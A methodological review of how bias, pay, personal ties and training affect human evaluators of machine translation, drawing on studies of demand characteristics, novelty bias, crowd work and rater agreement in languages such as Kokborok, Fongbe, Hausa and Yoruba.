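People may want to judge a system kindly if a friend built it or its developer is in the room. Friends and relatives helped Masakhane's volunteers in 2020, so personal ties could have affected their corrections. The most useful experiment on this question involved videos on mobile phones rather than translations.

### Identical videos in Bangalore

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore to measure the effect of demand characteristics, which are cues from which participants can learn what a researcher hopes to find. Their paper is titled *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, where HCI stands for human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology.

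The men were 200 students at the Indian Institute of Science, an elite graduate institute, and 250 drivers of auto rickshaws, Bangalore's three-wheeled taxis. Two female graduate students interviewed them. One was Indian, spoke the local language, Kannada, and had grown up in the neighbourhood. The other was a white foreigner who had been in the city for about a month. She could speak English with the students but needed the Indian interviewer to translate when she spoke with the drivers.

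In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, in random order. She said that she was trying to improve video players and that one of the phones used "my new player". Then she asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. Each combination of interviewer and group had 50 participants.

| Participants | Interviewer | Preferred her player | Preferred the other | Saw no difference | Ratio |
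|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |
| All | | 103 | 41 | 56 | 2.5 |

Overall, participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's player as the other one, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. This ratio excludes the 56 men who correctly saw no difference. The drivers' ratio of 5 for the foreign interviewer depends on only seven men who chose the other player, and it did not differ significantly from the local interviewer's 2.1.

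The second experiment gives stronger evidence that the interviewer mattered. Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halving its frame rate. The interviewer now claimed the worse video as her own. For comparison, other participants heard a script in which she claimed neither video.

| Participants | Who claimed the worse video | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
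|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

Only 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse video when nobody claimed it, but 27 did when the foreign interviewer said it was hers. The difference between the two interviewers was barely significant this time (p = 0.049), and the 27 to 19 majority for the worse video could still be due to chance. Even so, a researcher who had interviewed the drivers herself would have had no reason to conclude from their answers that the better video was better.

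The experiment cannot separate the effect of the foreign interviewer's status from the effect of having a second person present as translator. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women, which may also have affected the answers.

Participants often gave detailed reasons. One student praised the frame rate of the interviewer's player after watching two identical videos. Dell and colleagues think the men sincerely believed what they said. Some may instead have invented reasons to justify a polite answer, and one asked the interviewer not to be cross if his honest opinion "wasn't the right one". In either case, a convincing explanation is not evidence that a judgment is unbiased. Asking for reasons, as the Polish developers did, helps find faults in a model but does not solve this problem.

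### A preference for anything new

Participants could tell from the words "my new player" whose player it was and that it was new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) tested the effect of newness separately in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*. They gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically, but one was labelled "old" and the other "new", and they differed in details such as colour or font. The researchers varied which version was labelled "new" and which one people tried first.

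Up to 77% of participants, depending on the product, preferred the version labelled "new". In Bangalore, 72% of the men who had a preference between identical videos chose the interviewer's player. Novelty might therefore explain much of the Bangalore result, although the people and tasks were different. Novelty can't easily explain the difference between the interviewers in the second experiment, because both used the same words.

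The label had a small effect on performance as well as opinion. People missed their target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. The label also affected the ratings of people who were comfortable with technology, so choosing technically experienced evaluators is unlikely to help. Developers who ask a community to compare this year's model with last year's should hide which is which, even if no evaluator knows the developers.

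### Applying this to relatives and friends

The men in Bangalore had never met the interviewer, spent two or three minutes with her and gained nothing by pleasing her. A developer's cousin evaluating the output has more reason to be generous, because she may want the project to succeed and will see the developer again. Dell and colleagues also stress in their slides that the bias was substantial among the students, who were the interviewers' peers.

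However, the study did not test relatives, whose bias could be smaller. The drivers favoured the foreign interviewer more than the local one, so part of the effect may come from deference to someone of higher status. A sister may find it easier to call a translation nonsense than a driver speaking to a foreign scientist would. Trust may also make people more honest. Dell and colleagues cite research in Kenya in which people admitted lying to unfamiliar interviewers because they suspected the interviewers' motives.

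The task was also very different from judging language. Viewers have no basis for choosing between two identical videos, so a hint can easily decide the answer. A fluent speaker who sees "after meals" translated as "before meals" has a clear reason to object. Favouritism probably matters more in close cases, such as whether a slightly odd word is acceptable. Someone who corrects the output of a friend's model can favour it by leaving such words unchanged. This could have contributed to the very low HTER for the Yoruba survey in 2020, but it could not explain why the Dendi evaluator replaced nearly everything.

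### Volunteers compared with paid workers

Researchers have compared volunteers with paid workers mostly on images. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues used a task from Planet Hunters, a website where volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A star looks slightly dimmer when a planet passes in front of it, and volunteers mark these dips on a graph of the star's brightness. Scientists had added artificial dips to some of the graphs, so they knew the right answers.

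Mao and colleagues gave the same graphs to 356 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three payment schemes and set the rates so that workers in each group would earn roughly $5 an hour. Precision is the share of a person's marks that are real dips, and recall is the share of real dips that the person marks.

| Group | Precision | Recall | Marks per graph | Seconds per graph |
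|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Paid per mark | 0.635 | 0.485 | 1.90 | 28 |
| Paid per graph | 0.660 | 0.454 | 1.38 | 21 |
| Paid per minute | 0.713 | 0.497 | 1.35 | 35 |

Volunteers found slightly more of the real dips than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute made fewer false marks. Volunteers also handled the hardest graphs better. They were slower, though their times may include answering extra questions that the paid workers did not have to answer.

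Workers paid per mark made many more marks, while those paid per graph hurried and missed the most dips. Workers stayed for a median of 9 minutes when paid per mark, 15 when paid per graph and 18 when paid per minute. Many said they stopped because they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some feared that a rejection would hurt their record on the site, and others did not want to supply bad data. Mao and colleagues do not report how many volunteers dropped out.

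*To Play or Not to Play* (Krause and Kizilcec, 2015) compared unpaid players of online games with paid crowd workers. Both groups did either a simple task, labelling images, or a harder one, reading a short English text and writing a question that it answered. Judges who did not know who had written each response rated its quality from 0 to 1. The groups did about equally well on the images, but on the texts the players averaged 0.92 and the paid workers 0.78.

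Krause and Kizilcec suggest that players were more selective, because a player who disliked the game would leave, while a paid worker might continue for the money. In ten days the image game attracted 837 players and the text game only 238. They also analysed only people who had given at least ten responses, which excluded the players who gave up quickly.

The gap was larger in *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* by Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues (2022). Volunteers and Mechanical Turk workers looked for signs of damage or restoration in aerial photographs of Louisiana's wetlands. The volunteers' majority answer matched the experts' answer for 89.6% of images, compared with 70.4% for the paid workers. Always answering "no" would have scored 67.1%. The volunteers had cast far more votes per image, but when the researchers reduced the volunteer votes to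 the same number as the paid votes, the volunteers' accuracy fell only to 86.5%.

These workers received $1.30 regardless of how many images they labelled or how well they labelled them. The result may therefore reflect that payment scheme more than paid work in general. Paid workers labelled an average of 106 images each. Volunteers labelled 65 without a progress counter and 135 with one, and many left after fewer than ten. Recruiting enough volunteers also took months.

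*Evaluating the impact of digital filters on the aesthetic appeal of photographs* (Povoa, 2014), a master's thesis, gives the most detailed figures on dropout. People rated photographs from one to five stars in a Facebook app. The volunteers either came from the researchers' personal network or found the app online. The paid workers came from a crowd-work site and earned $0.30 per set of 20 images.

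| | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the app | 414 | 258 |
| Completed a first set | 133 (32%) | 172 (67%) |
| Passed the reliability checks | 96 | 113 |

Many volunteers left when the app asked for access to their Facebook profile, so lack of pay was not the only reason for dropping out. Of the people who completed a set, Povoa excluded 27.8% of the volunteers and 34.3% of the paid workers as unreliable, and concluded that the volunteers had taken the task more seriously. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. One of the checks also excluded anyone who answered more than one question about the images wrongly, and paid workers had more chances to do so because they rated more images on average.

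### How far these results apply to language

None of these studies randomly assigned people to be paid or unpaid. The volunteers and the paid workers came from different places, and the volunteers had chosen a subject or game they liked. The comparison can still help an organiser choose between an existing group of enthusiasts and a crowd-work site, but it does not show what would happen if the organiser started paying the enthusiasts.

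In low-resource languages, the paid and unpaid evaluators may be the same people. A short tutorial can teach almost anyone to spot a dip in a graph, but not to read Fon, so an organiser who offers money for Fon evaluations would recruit from the same small community that supplies the volunteers. The difference in quality between paid and unpaid evaluations would therefore probably be smaller than in the wetland study.

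The tasks resemble language evaluation to different degrees. Looking for dips is similar to marking errors in a translation, since the evaluator can miss errors or mark ones that aren't there. By analogy, paying evaluators for each error they mark would probably make a model look worse than it is. Rating photographs is closer to voting in an arena, because neither ratings nor votes can be checked against a right answer. Only the task of writing questions about a text depended on reading, but it was in English and the players took part for fun, often without knowing what the task was for.

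Paying by the hour seems safest for an organiser who can afford it, because it gives evaluators no reason to hurry or invent errors. Volunteers can do equally careful work, but the organiser should expect many to leave early and should tell new ones quickly whether they are doing the work correctly. This comparison does not address whether it is fair to ask people to do the work unpaid.

### Evaluators from the researchers' own circle

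Researchers still recruit through people they know. *Pushback in a Haystack*, published in October 2026, drew its ten annotators from the author team and its personal networks, two each for English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They read 1,000 lines from chatbots' answers to users who had made false statements, and highlighted phrases that contradicted, praised or confirmed what the user had said. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.80 for German to 0.89 for Yoruba, much higher than in most of the community translation projects.

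Part of this agreement comes from the procedure. Training everyone to apply the categories independently would have taken too long, so the annotators for the other four languages started from the lead annotator's labels on an English machine translation of each line. They could change these labels and sometimes did. For example, both German annotators rejected some adjectives that the lead annotator had labeled as praise. But if both Yoruba annotators missed a phrase that the lead annotator had also missed, their shared mistake would count as agreement and raise their kappa.

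The annotators had no obvious reason to favour any of the chatbots, which came from companies such as Google and OpenAI. But they may have known what the researchers hoped to find, and friends who favour no system can still share the researchers' expectations about the result.

Agreement cannot reveal a bias that all the evaluators share. A score has three parts:

score = real quality + shared bias + individual error

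Agreement between raters falls when their individual errors grow, but it can stay high when they share a bias, because the bias shifts their scores in the same direction. Suppose two relatives judge 100 translations, of which 50 are acceptable. Both accept all the good ones and the same 20 bad ones. Their kappa is a perfect 1, although a fifth of their judgments are wrong.

In the Bangalore data, 42 drivers told the foreign interviewer that one of two identical videos was better, and 35 of them chose hers. Two of these drivers picked at random would have agreed about 72% of the time.

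Ties to an organiser do not always reduce accuracy. Healthy Gulf, a charity that campaigns against wetland loss, helped to run the wetland project, and its members might have been inclined to see damage where there was none. Gandhi and colleagues found that the 91 members and 249 non-members who answered an optional survey were equally accurate, at 79.0%. However, these respondents were unusually active volunteers, and belonging to a charity is a weaker tie than being the developer's brother.

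### Matching remedies to biases

Dell and colleagues recommend that researchers distance themselves from any particular design, reduce the social differences between interviewers and participants, ask for facts instead of opinions, and check the answers against other kinds of data. Most of these remedies are easy to adapt to language evaluation, but each deals with a different problem.

| Problem | Remedy | Limitation |
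|---|---|---|
| Favouring a friend's system | Hide which system produced each output | Developers may recognise their own model's mistakes |
| Favouring the new version | Remove version names and dates | Evaluators may guess from the style |
| An advantage for whichever output comes first | Randomise order and position | Does not reduce favouritism |
| Careless or overly generous scoring | Mix in outputs of known quality | Someone who reads the language must prepare them |
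| Politeness to the person collecting answers | Use a collector with no stake in the system | Evaluators may still know who built it |
| Unknown effect of personal ties | Record relationships and include outsiders | Does not remove the bias |

Randomising the order is the easiest remedy, but Dell and colleagues still found a strong preference for the interviewer's player after doing so. Hiding the source deals with favouritism more directly, but it requires at least two sources, and Masakhane had only one model per language in 2020. An organiser in that position could mix in translations from a commercial system or a person and leave all the translations unlabelled.

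Even members of a research team can make useful comparisons this way. *Pushback in a Haystack* compared translations of its Hindi test questions because the team suspected that the existing one, supposedly done by a human, was poor. Hindi-speaking co-authors saw 50 questions, each with the existing translation, a new machine translation and a machine-edited version in shuffled order. The new translation won 45% of the votes, the edited version 38% and the existing translation 17%. Because the versions were unlabelled, the co-authors could not simply vote for their own team's work, but they had already noticed the existing translation's archaic style and may have recognised it.

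The organiser can also use known items to measure favouritism by borrowing the Bangalore design. Evaluators would see a few pairs of identical translations, with one in each pair labelled as the local team's work. If they consistently preferred the labelled one, the organiser would know that the label affected them. Because this misleads volunteers, the organiser should explain it afterwards. The labels must not appear in the main evaluation.

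Factual questions about a translated text work even when evaluators know who made the model. For example, the organiser can ask a relative who has not seen the English version of a medicine leaflet when to take the tablets, rather than whether the leaflet is well translated. Even if she likes the person who made the model, an answer such as "before meals" shows that the translation has failed if it doesn't match the English.

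Recording evaluators' ties to the developer is useful only if friends and strangers judge some of the same translations. If friends score those translations 12 points higher on average, the organiser can report both averages or rely on the strangers' scores. In a language with few readers, almost everyone able to judge the output may know the developer. There may then be no strangers to compare with, so it matters more to hide where the translations came from.

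## Comparisons of trained evaluators and ordinary speakers

Organisers who rely on ordinary speakers need to know how far those speakers' judgments differ from a trained evaluator's. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (Nyalang and Debbarma, 2026) compares ratings of the same translations by both kinds of evaluator. About 1.5 million people speak Kokborok, mostly in the Indian state of Tripura, where it is an official language alongside Bengali.

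### Three readers of Kokborok

Three volunteers rated a model's translations of 50 everyday English sentences for adequacy and fluency from 1 to 5, without knowing each other's ratings. One was a linguist with expertise in the structure of Kokborok, one was a native speaker who researches Kokborok linguistics, and one was a native speaker without such training.

| Evaluator | Mean adequacy | Mean fluency |
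|---|---|---|
| Linguist | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Native researcher | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Untrained native speaker | 3.64 | 3.54 |

| Pair | Adequacy kappa | Fluency kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Linguist and researcher | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Linguist and untrained speaker | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Researcher and untrained speaker | 0.00 | 0.02 |

With 50 translations, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The linguist and the researcher clearly agreed with each other more than either did with the untrained speaker. The difference between 0.13 and 0.00 could easily be due to chance.

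Nyalang and Debbarma attribute the low figures to the way non-experts interpret rating scales. That is plausible, but one untrained speaker can't represent all non-experts. Kokborok has nine dialects, and this speaker may have used a different one from the model. The model writes in the Roman alphabet, while some official documents use Bengali script, so the speaker may have had little practice reading Kokborok in Roman letters. The speaker may also have misunderstood the scale or rushed. The paper doesn't report the evaluators' dialects or reading skills.

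Two more untrained speakers would have made the result much more informative. If the three had agreed with each other but not with the linguist, they would probably have been applying a different standard. If they had all disagreed with one another, their ratings would have been unreliable.

The paper does not name the evaluators or report whether they knew the authors. Debbarma may well know at least one of the trained evaluators, since he works in the Department of Kokborok at Tripura University and few people research Kokborok linguistics. If the linguist and the researcher studied or taught together, they may have learned the same idea of correct Kokborok. That would make them agree more often without making either a better judge of what other speakers understand.

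### Agreeing on the average but not on the sentences

The three evaluators' mean adequacy scores differ by only 0.2 points, although the untrained speaker hardly agreed with the others on individual sentences. This can happen because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. In this invented example, two speakers rate the same four translations as a linguist:

| Translation | Linguist | Speaker A | Speaker B |
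|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Kappa with linguist | – | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Weighted kappa with linguist | – | 0.20 | −0.60 |

Speaker A rates every translation within one point of the linguist and agrees about which two are better. Speaker B ranks the translations in exactly the opposite order from the linguist. Ordinary kappa is the same for both speakers because it counts only exact matches, so a 4 against a 5 is treated the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, here with penalties proportional to the difference between ratings, is higher for Speaker A because it penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

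Raters using five-point scales often differ by only one point. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, three people rated 300 items. Their scores matched exactly in 51% of comparisons and were within one point in 79%. Ordinary kappa would treat the 28% that differed by one point as complete disagreements. *M-GATE* instead reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, using a version that takes the order of the scores into account.

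Nyalang and Debbarma do not report whether they weighted their kappas. If they did not, the untrained speaker may have been much like speaker A. Greater strictness alone can't explain the result, because someone who always scored a point lower would have an average a full point lower, and the largest gap between averages is 0.26. The speaker must have scored some translations higher than the trained evaluators did and others lower. The share of ratings within one point of each other would show how large these differences were.

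Similar averages are also weak evidence that everyone judged carefully. A person who gave two-thirds of the translations a 4 and the rest a 3, without reading any of them, would average 3.67. The Kokborok evaluation included only one model, so there is no way to check for this. If the evaluators had also rated a clearly worse model, a careful reader should have given it a lower average.

### What "native speaker" leaves out

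People who speak a language well cannot always read it. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) recruited 13 volunteers through academic networks to judge translations from English into Hausa and Fongbe (also called Fon), and asked them to rate their own skills from 1 to 5.

| Evaluators | Speaking | Listening | Reading | Writing |
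|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fongbe (7 people) | 4.57 | 4.71 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Hausa (6 people) | 4.50 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 3.50 |

The two groups speak and understand their languages about equally well, but the Fongbe speakers are much less confident with text. Adjovi and colleagues explain that schools in Nigeria and Niger teach standard Hausa spelling, while few people are formally taught written Fongbe. Written Fongbe marks tone with accents, which distinguish the words for harvest, build and neck. A weak reader could overlook a wrong accent or reject a correct sentence because it was hard to read, so it is unclear whether poor reading skills would make the scores too high or too low.

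The researchers analyzed ratings from three evaluators per language to keep the comparison balanced. They do not report how they chose these evaluators, and the table covers everyone they recruited, so the skills of the six whose ratings they used are unknown. They describe the scores as coming from native speakers, but only four of the six Hausa recruits were native speakers, and one of the other two rated their own Hausa as intermediate.

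The evaluators judged 50 sentences from each of three models released in 2024 and 2025, without knowing which model produced which translation. The table gives their overall scores, from 1 to 5, and each model's share of the votes for best of the three.

| Model | Fongbe score | Fongbe votes | Hausa score | Hausa votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.20 | 99% | 3.37 | 13% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.05 | – | 4.46 | 59% |
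| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.03 | – | 4.19 | 28% |

Adjovi and colleagues describe how they calculated ordinary and weighted kappa but publish no agreement figures. The votes give some idea of agreement, since the Fongbe evaluators almost unanimously chose Gemini as the best model. They could therefore recognize a large difference despite their limited experience with written Fongbe. The other two models' average scores were close to the minimum, which means that almost every rating was a 1. Those averages differ by 0.02, or about three points across 150 ratings, which is too little to rank one model above the other.

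Hausa evaluators preferred GPT-4o Mini, although Claude scored highest on all five automatic metrics. Adjovi and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.5 between metrics and people for Hausa and 1.0 for Fongbe, and conclude that the metrics' reliability depends on the language. Three models are too few to support that conclusion. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would have a one in six chance of matching the evaluators' ranking perfectly, and an even chance of a correlation of 0.5 or more. The Fongbe figure also doesn't match the rankings printed to explain it, in which second and third place are reversed between BLEU and the evaluators. The correlation between those rankings is 0.5, the same as for Hausa.

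Organisers should ask separately how well people read, write and understand the language, and how well they know the source language. Someone who reads Fongbe slowly may still be able to choose the better of two outputs, even if they can't post-edit. People can overrate or underrate their own skills, so a short test would help. For example, an organiser could show people five pairs of sentences, with the sentences in each pair differing by one tone mark, and ask what each sentence means.

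Another option is to read the translations aloud to good speakers who rarely read. They could judge whether the wording is natural and the message clear, but not the spelling. The person reading aloud would have to resist correcting mistakes.

### Faults that people can find without speaking the language

Some checks require little knowledge of the language. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) organised an audit of 205 single-language text collections from five large public datasets. Volunteers judged samples, and some did not speak the languages they judged. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others less than half of the sentences were of acceptable quality. Kreutzer and colleagues report that even people who were not proficient in a language could easily detect such problems.

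Adjovi and colleagues found similar faults in the reference translations for their Fongbe test. One supposed Fongbe sentence was Chinese written in Roman letters, and another was a string of corrupted characters. A volunteer who knew no Fongbe could have removed both, leaving the fluent readers more time for harder cases.

Non-speakers are still not suitable judges of translations. They can notice an obviously foreign script or a word repeated many times, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning will look fine to them. They could also miss output in the wrong language if it resembled the right one.

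### Professional translators, researchers and crowd workers

Research on larger languages between 2018 and 2021 compared professional translators with other evaluators more thoroughly. Much of it responded to Microsoft's 2018 claim that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Microsoft had relied on bilingual crowd workers to evaluate the translations.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, asked two professional translators and three language-technology researchers to rank a human translation and machine translations by Microsoft and Google. On 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, the professionals clearly preferred the human translation to Microsoft's. The researchers also ranked it first, but their preference was not statistically significant. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) discuss the experiment further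 in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*.

Agreement (kappa) was 0.25 between the two professional translators and 0.13 among the three researchers. Every pair of researchers agreed less than the translators did, with kappas between 0.06 and 0.20. Still, 0.25 is low, and two translators are a small sample.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of translation training from that of command of English. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging text in their second language, whereas one of the translators was a native English speaker and may have noticed unnatural English because they grew up with the language. Unlike the researchers, community evaluators usually judge output in their own language. They may therefore be better at noticing unnatural wording than these results suggest, and worse at noticing a misread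 English source.

Several studies found untrained evaluators more lenient than trained ones. Läubli and colleagues cite earlier work on 11 languages in which crowd workers gave higher adequacy and fluency scores than professional translators and did very little post-editing, which would make HTER look better. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) also found that people without translation skills were more lenient, but asks whether their view should count, since most users of machine translation are not translators either. In the Kokborok evaluation, the untrained speaker instead gave the lowest average scores, but one person's scores are weak evidence against the pattern.

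Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) made a far larger comparison in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They took ten sets of translations, some of them by people, for each of two language pairs from WMT 2020. Six professional translators per language pair marked errors under MQM, and three of the six judged each sentence. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, usually 1 for a minor one, and 25 for a completely garbled sentence. Other professionals and crowd workers then scored the same translations from 0 to 6, so the researchers could compare the two groups on the same scale.

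The table shows how closely each group's ranking matched the one from error marking. The rank correlations come from the average scores that Freitag and colleagues published.

| Evaluators and scale | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Other professionals, 0 to 6 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| WMT's original raters, 0 to 100 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

The professionals ranked the systems in nearly the same order with a simple score as with detailed error marking. An organiser whose trained evaluators have little time could therefore use a simple score to compare systems. However, the two methods agreed much less on single sentences, where their correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.5. If there are no ties, this means they put two randomly chosen translations in the same order about 75% of the time.

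Freitag and colleagues' English–German results complicate their conclusion that crowd evaluation is unreliable. WMT's original raters for that pair were researchers and translators, yet the crowd's ranking was much closer than theirs to the professionals'. The WMT raters supplied about half a rating per sentence for each system, compared with one from the crowd, and used a different scale. They also ranked a deliberately free human translation last of ten, while the professionals marking errors ranked it third. The amount of data and the method evidently mattered as well as the evaluators' occupation.

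For Chinese–English, the crowd did poorly by either method. Crowd workers using the 0 to 6 scale gave a machine system the highest average and put one of the two human translations seventh. They rated nearly everything highly, which made the systems hard to tell apart. Their averages lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so small fluctuations could change the order. The professionals' averages on the same scale lay between 3.89 and 4.34. The spreads differed more for English–German, at 0.46 points for the crowd and 1.84 for the professionals.

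Professional translators also differ in how they mark errors. The strictest English–German translator recorded 23% more error points than average, and the most lenient recorded 15% fewer. One translator found relatively few errors of meaning but often marked the style as awkward, a category that another hardly used. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the agreement between pairs of these translators as 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English.

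Freitag and colleagues estimate that reproducing their ranking closely would take about 950 professional judgments per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. A project in which three volunteers each judge the same 50 translations has 150 judgments. That can be enough to separate Gemini from the other two models in Fongbe, but not to rank systems as close in quality as the best at WMT. For a fixed number of judgments, the estimates were more accurate when evaluators read three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than when they read long stretches of a few. Small projects could easily sample sentences this way.

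### Translators as evaluators of African languages

*AFRIDOC-MT* (Alabi, Azime and colleagues, 2025) used paid evaluators for five African languages. The researchers first hired four expert translators per language to translate health and technology articles from English. Three native speakers per language, most of them from this group, then scored models' translations of each document from 0 to 100 under Error Span Annotation. Each evaluator judged 80 documents, including 30 that all three judged so that the researchers could measure agreement.

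| Language | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Yoruba | 0.81 |
| Hausa | 0.57 |
| Zulu | 0.54 |
| Amharic | 0.46 |
| Swahili | 0.40 |

Alabi and colleagues consider most of these values relatively low and attribute them to the fine scale, but the Yoruba evaluators used the same scale and reached 0.81. Agreement tends to be higher when translations differ greatly in quality. Average scores for Yoruba health documents ranged from 4 to 65, depending on the model and method, compared with 51 to 68 for Swahili. This difference may explain why agreement was higher for Yoruba than for Swahili, but it does not explain Amharic, where scores ranged from 2 to 65 and alpha was only 0.46. Hiring people with translation experience evidently did not ensure a shared standard.

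The translators were not entirely neutral, because the researchers had trained two of the three models on their translations, and the output may have contained their preferred terms and phrasing. The third model, the long-outdated GPT-3.5, scored 7.5 on Yoruba health articles when it translated them sentence by sentence, while one of the specially trained models scored 65.1. Favouritism is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In Swahili, the translators scored GPT-3.5 higher, at 66.5 against 57.9, so they did not simply reward output that resembled their own work.

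The evaluators received $55 each, or about 69 cents per document. As translators, they had earned 50 cents per sentence. Documents in the collection average 30 sentences or more, so unless the researchers picked short ones, evaluation paid far less for the same amount of text. This could encourage people to read quickly.

*SSA-COMET* (2025), which developed an automatic metric for African languages, also shows that training does not guarantee close agreement. Its organisers followed AfriMTE's training procedure and had two evaluators per language pair score the same 300 translations. Agreement was weaker for English–Igbo and English–Zulu, and the organisers removed low-quality ratings before using those data. Untrained speakers might have agreed even less, but the project did not include any for comparison.

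### How many ordinary speakers to recruit

Organisers who cannot find trained evaluators can average the scores of several ordinary speakers. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much this helps:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of evaluators and *r* is the reliability of one evaluator, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between translations rather than individual error. Organisers can estimate *r* from the correlation between two people's scores for the same translations. The formula resembles the one for relatives who judge together, but there *r* was the correlation between people's errors, so a high value was bad.

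If one speaker's ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the combined ratings of five speakers have a reliability of (5 × 0.3) / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68.

| Reliability of one evaluator | 2 evaluators | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 10 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The combined ratings of ten speakers, each with a reliability of 0.3, are about as reliable as those of three trained evaluators, each with a reliability of 0.6. Recruiting more people is therefore a reasonable substitute for training when a language has many willing readers and no linguists, but an organiser with only three readers would do better to spend time on practice and discussion. The gains from adding speakers also diminish. Going from one speaker to five raises reliability from 0.30 to 0.68, and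 the next five add only 0.13.

The formula also makes published reliability figures comparable. *SSA-COMET* required, among other things, a reliability above 0.5 for the average of two evaluators before accepting a language pair without further filtering. That corresponds to only about 0.33 for one evaluator. If the alpha values in *AFRIDOC-MT* were calculated by treating the scores as numbers, they are roughly single-evaluator reliabilities, and averaging three evaluators would give about 0.67 for Swahili and 0.93 for Yoruba. The formula does not work with ordinary kappa, which ignores how far apart two scores are, so the Kokborok speaker's 0.13 cannot be used to calculate how many such speakers could replace a linguist.

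Averaging ratings removes only the errors that evaluators make independently. If ten evaluators all think that the fluency scale measures politeness, their average will be a very stable measure of politeness. A shared dialect preference even raises the reliability that the formula predicts.

For example, suppose that 30% of the variation in one person's scores comes from how well the translation would serve speakers in general, 30% from whether it uses words from that person's own dialect, and 40% from individual error. Ten evaluators from the same town would share the dialect preference, so the correlation between any two evaluators' scores would be 0.6, and the formula would give their average a reliability of 0.94. But only about 47% of the variation in that average would reflect how well the translations would serve speakers in general. With a thousand evaluators from the town, this share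 would rise only to about 50%.

If the ten raters come from different regions and their dialect preferences are unrelated, the correlation between any two falls to 0.3 and the predicted reliability falls to 0.81. The panel looks less reliable, but about 81% of the variation in its average now reflects how well the translations would serve speakers in general.

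## Stakeholders as evaluators: field studies, interviews and arguments

A patient who follows a translated leaflet has more at stake than a linguist who scores it. People who want such patients to help evaluate language models usually rely on at least one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

One claim is that speakers notice faults that outsiders miss. An organiser can test this by giving the same output to speakers and to people who don't know the language, then checking the faults each group reports.

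Another claim is that users know which faults matter, though a patient may complain about a clumsy greeting and overlook a wrong dose. Testing this claim requires observing how people use the text, for example by comparing the errors that patients call serious in a leaflet with the mistakes people make when they follow it.

Some people also argue that those affected by a system have a right to judge it, however good they are at finding errors. Similarly, voters can decide whether a town should build a bridge without knowing how to build one. Evidence can show whom a system affects, whether they want a say and whether anyone acts on their decision, but it can't prove that the right exists.

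A person can accept one claim without accepting the others. For example, a hospital might hire speakers to find errors but give them no say in whether it uses the model.

### Faults in Icelandic test material

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examines samples from 12 test sets that measure how well language models handle Icelandic, and gives good examples of faults that only a speaker would notice. Three of its authors, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled each sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. Because they were trained evaluators, the results do not show what ordinary speakers would have found.

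| Test | Source of the Icelandic text | Items checked | Valid | Severely flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | 0% | Nearly all |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | Under 10% | – |
| ARC, version used by EuroEval | Machine translation | 112 | 20% | 37% |
| ARC, version used by Miðeind | Machine translation | 112 | 55% | 7% |
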